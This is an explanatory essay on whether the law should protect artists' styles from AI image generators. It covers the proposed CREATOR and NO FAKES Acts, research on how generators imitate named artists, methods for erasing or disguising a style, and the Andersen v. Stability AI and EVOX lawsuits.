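Adobe, the maker of Photoshop, has been seeking since 2023 a new right that would cover some of the remaining harm. Fox Business' *Adobe tells Congress to give artists the right to block AI* reports that in July 2023 Dana Rao, then Adobe's general counsel, asked a Senate committee for a federal right against anyone "intentionally attempting to impersonate" an artist's style or likeness. Fortune's *Adobe wants victims of genAI impersonation to sue the impersonator* (2023) says artists could seek statutory damages, which are sums fixed by law that a plaintiff can collect without proving a loss. Artists would sue the person using the tool rather than the company that made it, which suits Adobe because it sells AI image tools.

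A version of the idea reached Congress on 2 June 2026, when three members of the U.S. House of Representatives introduced the *CREATOR Act* (2026). It would create a right against "stylistic impersonation", separate from both copyright and trademark. The right would last for the artist's life and at least ten years after it. To win, an artist would have to prove all of the following:

- The picture is a still image, and AI made all or a significant part of it.
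- Someone deliberately set up, prompted or marketed the AI to emulate visual characteristics that run consistently through the artist's published work and that the public associates with the artist. An artist's name in a prompt can serve as evidence of this.
- The picture reproduces a combination of those characteristics in a way that is likely either to mislead a reasonable viewer about its source or approval, or "to affect the commercial market for the visual artist's work".
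- The defendant sold or publicly distributed it without written permission, and either knew that it was a stylistic impersonation or deliberately avoided finding out.

The bill would set statutory damages of $10,000 to $150,000 for each work. The company behind a general-purpose generator would be liable only if it had both configured the system to imitate a specific artist and advertised that ability. An artist could not sue under the bill over training data alone.

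In *The CREATOR Act is the protection artists need* (2026), Adobe presents the bill as drawing a line between inspiration and impersonation. The bill doesn't require anyone to be fooled, though the word "impersonation" suggests it does. Harm to the artist's market is enough, so a client who gets a cheap Rutkowski lookalike and tells everyone that AI made it could still be liable. The bill would in effect create a right in style, limited to deliberate imitation with AI. The sponsors exclude genres, movements and "commonly used visual styles", but a court would still have to decide what an artist's style is, which in Rutkowski's case means separating his contribution from fantasy painting in general.

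Adobe also says the bill would not restrict fan work, but the bill's exclusions don't include it. They cover criticism, parody, teaching, history, news and fleeting resemblance. The bill's definition of public distribution also includes posting a picture online for free. The liability clause mentions "publicly distributing, or otherwise commercially exploiting", so a fan could argue that only commercial distribution counts, though a judge might disagree.

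Artists could also sign away the right, since the bill makes it fully assignable. An illustrator with little bargaining power might have to give up the rights to her style as well as her pictures to get a job.

BillTrack50's *CREATOR Act* (2026) lists the bill as in committee, with no action since the day its sponsors introduced it. The better-known NO FAKES Act has advanced further, but the text introduced in May (U.S. Senate, *NO FAKES Act of 2026*) covers a "highly realistic electronic representation" of an identifiable person's voice or visual likeness. That would include a fake video of Rutkowski but not a fake Rutkowski painting. Trendacosta (2026), in *Tell Congress*, argues for the EFF that the bill would create a property right in a person's "look, voice, and general style", but the definition in the introduced text does not support the claim about style.

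The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved NO FAKES, a bill to ban realistic fakes of people, on 18 June, as Donaldson (2026) reports for the law firm Holland & Knight. Marsha Blackburn, a co-sponsor, tried to pass it without a formal vote on 30 September, but Ted Cruz blocked it over free-speech concerns, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). A right in style would probably meet more free-speech opposition than this bill did, because style is so hard to define.

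### Three pictures

Suppose a small publisher types "wizard fighting a dragon, by Greg Rutkowski" and prints the result on a novel. People who want style protected see this as the central case, because the publisher has used Rutkowski's years of work to avoid paying him or anyone like him. Samuelson, the EFF and Google would consider the publisher free to use the cover unless it reproduces a particular painting. Under laws that protect names, the outcome depends on what the publisher prints. Printing "Cover art by Greg Rutkowski" would probably be false endorsement, but readers never see a name that appears only in the prompt.

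The CREATOR Act would give Rutkowski a claim even then, because the prompt is evidence of intent and the cover competes with the work he sells. The publisher might answer that it had copied the phrase from a guide to good prompts and had never heard of him. Given how people used his name in 2022, that could well be true. The publisher could also fairly argue that the cover looks like fantasy art in general.

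The case for protection is much weaker for a Ghibli-style family photograph, although the style is far easier to recognise. A full right in style would let the studio object, or perhaps Hayao Miyazaki, since it is not obvious which of them would own the right. Those who would leave style free would object only if the picture included a character from one of the films. A law about names wouldn't cover such pictures either, because nobody looking at Janu Lingeswaran's picture of his cat, for example, would think the studio had drawn it.

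Unlike the family, OpenAI might face a claim for false endorsement if its promotion of the trend led people to believe that Ghibli had approved, but few people seem to have believed that. The CREATOR Act protects only human artists, so Ghibli could sue under it only if someone such as Miyazaki had assigned the studio his right. Ghibli would then have to show that family portraits mislead viewers or affect the market for his work. Even then, OpenAI would not be liable unless it had configured ChatGPT to imitate a specific artist and advertised that it had.

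The cartoon of Dolly Parton with Brendan Loper's signature on it should be the easiest of the three, because people who disagree about protecting style can still agree that his name does not belong on a drawing he did not make. Strangers wrote to ask him if it was his, which is evidence of actual confusion. But existing laws mostly deal with people who use a name to sell something, and the fan who posted the cartoon was selling nothing and had not asked for a signature. Loper would have a stronger claim against OpenAI, which charges many of its users, but he would have to persuade a court that a company uses a cartoonist's name when its software adds the name unprompted.

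The CREATOR Act would probably not help him. The bill exempts pictures from a general-purpose generator unless someone deliberately targeted a specific artist, and the fan asked for a New Yorker-style cartoon without naming a cartoonist.

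## The evidence and the lawsuit that bear on the dispute

A publisher who types "by Greg Rutkowski" may not get anything close to his style. The result depends on the generator, the rest of the prompt and how many of his paintings the developers used in training. Researchers have measured all three factors to some extent, though mostly on older models.

### What the models reproduce

Software can often tell from a picture alone which artist the user named in the prompt. In *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images*, Su, Shechtman and colleagues (2025) chose 110 artists whom Stable Diffusion users often name and assembled 1.95 million pictures from four generators: Stable Diffusion 1.5, its successor SDXL, PixArt-Σ and Midjourney. They tested several methods of identifying the name, and none was right more than 91% of the time, but random guessing would be right only 1% of the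 time among 100 artists, or 10% among ten.

Naming an artist in a prompt therefore has a detectable effect on the image, though it doesn't always reproduce the artist's own style. Programs trained on generated pictures did best with long prompts, while one trained on real artworks did better on short prompts with unfamiliar artists. Su and colleagues conclude that recognising a generator's version of an artist and recognising the artist's real work are related but distinct problems. Hollie Mengert made a similar point about the model trained on her illustrations.

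A name also has less effect in a long prompt. Su and colleagues used CLIP to score how similar each picture was to the average of the artist's real works. SDXL's pictures scored 0.570 with short prompts, which gave only a subject and an artist, and 0.476 with long ones based on real users' prompts. In 2022 users often put Rutkowski's name in a long string of style terms, so many of the pictures behind the famous count of 93,000 probably looked less like his paintings than pictures from short prompts would have.

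Su and colleagues found that in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux, two newer models that anyone can download, an artist's name often had little or no effect on the style, even in a short prompt, and they left both models out of the dataset. The main text gives examples of this but no numbers. They suspect that the developers filtered the training data, and point out that users may still get a style by describing it. They did not test fine-tuned models, and a LoRA can make a model respond to a name that previously had no effect.

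An image generator seems to need a few hundred pictures to learn a style in its original training. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) put the threshold at 200 to 600 images, depending on the model and on whether it is imitating a face or an art style. They generated 1,000 pictures for each person or style with Stable Diffusion, scored their similarity to the training images, and looked for the number of training images at which the scores jump. Van Gogh, with about 213,000 images, is far above that threshold.

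The threshold is an estimate from finished models. To test it directly, researchers would have to retrain a model repeatedly with different numbers of pictures by one artist, which Verma and colleagues think could cost $10 million. They compared different artists instead, which assumes that one artist is about as easy to imitate as another. Their check supported this assumption, but they accept that it may not hold in general. The threshold is also a poor guide to fine-tuning. Ogbogu Kalu needed only 32 of Mengert's illustrations because he started with a model that could already generate images.

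Copying a particular training image, which researchers call memorisation, is much rarer than imitating a style and more likely to infringe copyright. The best-known measurement is Nicholas Carlini's 2023 test of Stable Diffusion 1.4. DeviantArt cited it in its defence against the artists' lawsuit, according to an August 2024 order in *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. DeviantArt argued that Carlini had found only 109 near-copies from 350,000 training images, or about one in 3,200. These were the most duplicated images in the training data, so the rate for an ordinary painting is probably lower still. The artists dispute the conclusions drawn from this sample.

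Fine-tuned models can inherit these copies. *The Null Is the Hard Part* (2026) reports that a set of 1,826 "trigger prompts" revealed 36 cases of memorisation in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 30 in Realistic Vision 5.1, a fine-tuned descendant. All but one of the 30 were also found in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The count depends a good deal on the statistical baseline, since a less careful one would have given 47 cases for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

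### Lost income and market dilution

Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz could not quantify the work they had lost to AI, and it is also hard to say how much of any loss comes from style imitation. A client might replace McKernan by using the artist's name in a prompt, or by asking for a fantasy portrait without naming anyone. Blocking artists' names would not affect the second kind of prompt.

In a random sample of 10,000 Midjourney prompts, Su and colleagues found that 74.5% named no artist, 14.7% named one and 10.8% named several. These figures don't measure lost sales, and people who need a book cover may name artists more often than people who are playing around.

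Sales records would be better evidence. If imitation by name caused much of the damage, the artists whom users named most often in prompts should have lost more work after August 2022 than similar painters whom users rarely named. The gap should also have narrowed after Stable Diffusion 2.0 largely stopped responding to Rutkowski's name, though perhaps not by much, since users could keep using the old version.

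Courts have mostly dealt with the broader harm, which they call market dilution: harm to a creator's sales from a flood of competing works that copy no particular work. It matters to artists because they can sue a company for copying their pictures in training without claiming to own a style, and the company will usually plead fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission. R Street Institute's *Market Dilution or Market Delusion* (2026) lists the four factors that courts weigh in deciding fair use: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the defendant used, and the effect on the market for the work, which is the factor that dilution arguments address.

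Two federal judges in California disagreed in the same week about whether competition from AI works that infringe nothing could count as market harm. Both cases were about books. Judge William Alsup, ruling on Anthropic's use of them, decided it could not. Two days later, on 25 June 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria took the opposite view in a case against Meta, as Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now* (2025) and Fenwick's *Two Federal Courts Rule* explain. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of the second ruling, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, he considered such "indirect substitution" to be "highly relevant". Meta still won, because the writers suing Meta had not supported the argument with evidence. The Copyright Office had accepted the theory in May 2025, in a pre-publication report on AI training, and had counted imitations of style as one form of dilution.

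Authors suing OpenAI had planned to rely on "Generative AI Floods and Dilutes the Market for Books", a study by their expert Tuhin Chakrabarty. OpenAI and Microsoft contended that the authors' lawyers had funded it, which the authors and the researchers denied under oath. The authors then dropped the study, and on 6 October 2026 Judge Sidney Stein barred them from citing it, according to PayAuthors' *Judge strikes the authors' supplemental expert report* (2026). Because nobody opposed the motion, he did not address whether the study was right or whether other evidence of dilution would be enough in his one-paragraph order.

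The first federal appeals court to rule on AI training has not settled the matter either. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had used material from the legal database Westlaw to train a competing search engine, as Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) reports. Direct competition with the copied product is a more familiar kind of harm than large numbers of AI-generated fantasy pictures. The judges also stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

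Even if courts accept dilution, it will only partly address the dispute over style. It could count against a company that trained on Rutkowski's paintings even if nobody typed his name, but it would not help an artist whose work the company never copied, however good the imitations were. Opponents reject the whole idea. R Street's essay is subtitled "Competition Is Not Infringement", and an illustrator who loses a job to a cheaper human illustrator has no legal claim.

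### Removing a style or disguising it

Developers can try to remove a style from a finished model. The usual method, concept erasure, adjusts the network so that a prompt with the artist's name has much the same effect as one without it. The name would then add nothing for the guidance formula to multiply.

Artists' styles are harder to remove from an image generator than faces or objects. In *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification*, Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026) studied the 16 layers through which the prompt steers the picture. They copied each layer in turn from a model with the target erased into the original model, and measured how much of the target disappeared. The most important layer accounted for 72% of the total effect for celebrities' faces, 26% for ordinary objects and 21% for artists' styles. Changing only a few layers will therefore leave much of the style in place.

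Removing an artist's style also affects pictures unrelated to the artist. For each target, Zhang and colleagues checked 24 other concepts, a third of them close to it, a third at a middle distance and a third far away. After they removed a style, the damage was spread almost evenly, with 34.5% falling on the close concepts and 32.5% on the far ones. For objects, the figures were 39.4% and 29.4%. The gap between styles and objects is modest in both experiments, and celebrities stand out more. But a developer who removed Rutkowski's style and then checked only other fantasy painters could easily miss the damage to unrelated pictures.

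Zhang and colleagues' alternative leaves the model unchanged and weakens the style as the image is generated. The program compares related prompts to find the internal signals that stay with the style when the subject changes, and suppresses them. They report that this weakens an artist's brushwork, texture and local colour while mostly preserving the objects and composition. It could suit a company that runs a generator on its own servers, but someone who has downloaded a model can skip the step.

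Artists can also alter their pictures before posting them. Glaze, the best-known tool for this, makes changes meant to be too small to see but which cause a model trained on the picture to learn a different style. A related tool, Nightshade, tries to corrupt the link between words and images during training. *StyleProtect* (2025) describes testing such tools by fine-tuning one set of models on an artist's untouched works and another on altered ones, then comparing how well each imitates the artist. The researchers also measure how much the alteration changes the picture, since an artist's portfolio has to look good to clients.

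None of this can help with pictures that companies have already collected, since altering a painting now does not change earlier copies. Verma and colleagues' threshold suggests that developers could keep each artist below about 200 training images, but users could still fine-tune the model afterwards.

Websites that ban pictures made with an artist's name in the prompt could try to detect them. Su and colleagues tested detection programs on an even mix of pictures made with and without an artist's name, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The best program was right 92.5% of the time for short prompts but only 70.7% for long ones. A website using it would wrongly accuse some people who hadn't named an artist.

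### Andersen v. Stability AI

In his *Order on Motions to Dismiss and Strike* of October 2023, Judge William Orrick called the complaint by the artists Sarah Andersen, McKernan and Ortiz "defective in numerous respects". He dismissed every claim except the one that Stability AI had infringed copyright by copying pictures for training. The artists filed an amended complaint that added seven plaintiffs, including Rutkowski, and another defendant, Runway AI, which had allegedly helped to train Stable Diffusion.

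In August 2024 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let the copyright claims in this version go ahead against all four companies. Orrick had not yet weighed any evidence, because at this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and asks whether they add up to a plausible claim. The artists argued that the companies had copied their works in training and that the finished models still contained copies in some form. They quoted Emad Mostaque, who had said that Stability AI compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could "recreate" any of them. They also cited Carlini's near-copies.

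Orrick dismissed the artists' claim of unjust enrichment. Their lawyers said the claim was about the generators' "ability to mimic Plaintiffs' artistic style", but the complaint had based it on the use of the artists' works, which is a matter for copyright law. Orrick gave them one more chance to rewrite the claim.

Rutkowski's part in the case depends mainly on his name and style. He was not among the six plaintiffs listed in the complaint as having registered copyrights in works included in LAION before the lawsuit began. He was one of five plaintiffs, with Andersen, Ortiz, Gerald Brom and Julia Kaye, who sued Midjourney under the Lanham Act. Users had typed his name far more often into Stable Diffusion than into Midjourney, but Midjourney had publicised it. Its chief executive, David Holz, had posted a list of 4,700 artists on Discord and called it "our style list". According to the complaint,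 Midjourney also had a public "showcase" that displayed pictures users had made with the plaintiffs' names.

The artists' first Lanham Act claim was false endorsement, because customers would think the artists had approved of Midjourney. Midjourney replied that nothing about the list was false. It cited another message in which Holz said the names came from "wikipedia and magic the gathering", and argued that nobody could therefore think the artists had agreed to anything. Orrick refused to consider that message yet because the two sides disputed what it meant. He also thought the showcase might mislead people even if the list did not.

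I would be surprised if many customers believed that 4,700 artists had signed up with Midjourney.

A survey of its subscribers could show otherwise, and the showcase is probably the better evidence, because it put individual names next to individual pictures.

The second claim concerned trade dress, the overall look of a product, which the law protects when buyers use it to identify the maker. This comes much closer to a right in style. The artists had to describe their looks, and some were more precise than others. Kaye described three-panel black-and-white comics, loosely inked with a thin pen of fixed width. Rutkowski's description, "lavish fantasy scenes rendered in a classical painting style", would fit many other painters.

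Orrick agreed that some of the descriptions were vague and possibly too broad, and that nobody could own "gritty fantasy paintings". But he found the claim plausible when he read them together with the sample pictures, Midjourney's use of the names and the artists' allegation that CLIP works as a "trade dress database" from which users can call up each artist's look. That allegation may be harder to prove than it was to plead, because CLIP stores learned associations rather than a file on each artist, and Su and colleagues' results suggest that the effect of a name varies with the generator and the prompt.

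Precedent is mostly against the artists. According to *McCarthy on Trademarks and Unfair Competition*, a standard treatise that Midjourney cited, courts "have almost uniformly said no" to trademark protection for an artist's style. Orrick acknowledged this in a footnote, but wrote that such cases "do not readily fit" allegations about CLIP and the promotion of artists' names. He put off deciding the argument until there was a fuller record.

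PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) reports that Orrick granted the artists more time in September 2026, over Stability AI's opposition. Opening expert reports, in which the artists may first put figures on their losses, are due on 8 December 2026. At a hearing on 29 September 2027, Orrick will consider whether any claims can be decided without a trial, known as summary judgment, and whether the artists can sue on behalf of a wider class. There is no trial date, but Orrick wrote that he does not expect to grant further delays.

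Getty Images has got past the same early stage with a more conventional trademark claim against Stability AI. In April 2026 a different judge in the same court let Getty proceed, as Bloomberg Law's *Getty’s AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability’s Bid for Dismissal* (2026) reports. Getty is defending its own well-known mark, so it does not have to show that a style can work as a trademark.

### The EVOX motion

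Another court may rule on whether a "look" can be protected before Orrick does. In July 2026 EVOX Productions (2026), which owns a collection of car photographs, sued Stability AI, Runway, DeviantArt and Hugging Face in another federal court in California. It says about 104,000 of its photographs were in the LAION datasets. On 12 October Stability AI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that EVOX was trying to protect a photographic "look" (white backgrounds, camera height and lighting) rather than expression. PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026) gives the hearing date as 11 January 2027.

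A win for Stability AI on this point would not necessarily hurt Rutkowski. Plain backgrounds and even lighting are common in product photography, and a painter makes many more choices than those. The legal basis also differs, since EVOX's claim about the pictures falls under copyright law and Rutkowski's claim about his style falls under trademark law.

Stability AI also argues that EVOX is too late to sue over training, because Stable Diffusion and the LAION datasets were public by October 2022, more than three years before the complaint. If the court agrees, many artists who have not yet sued because they were waiting for the outcome of Andersen could face the same objection.
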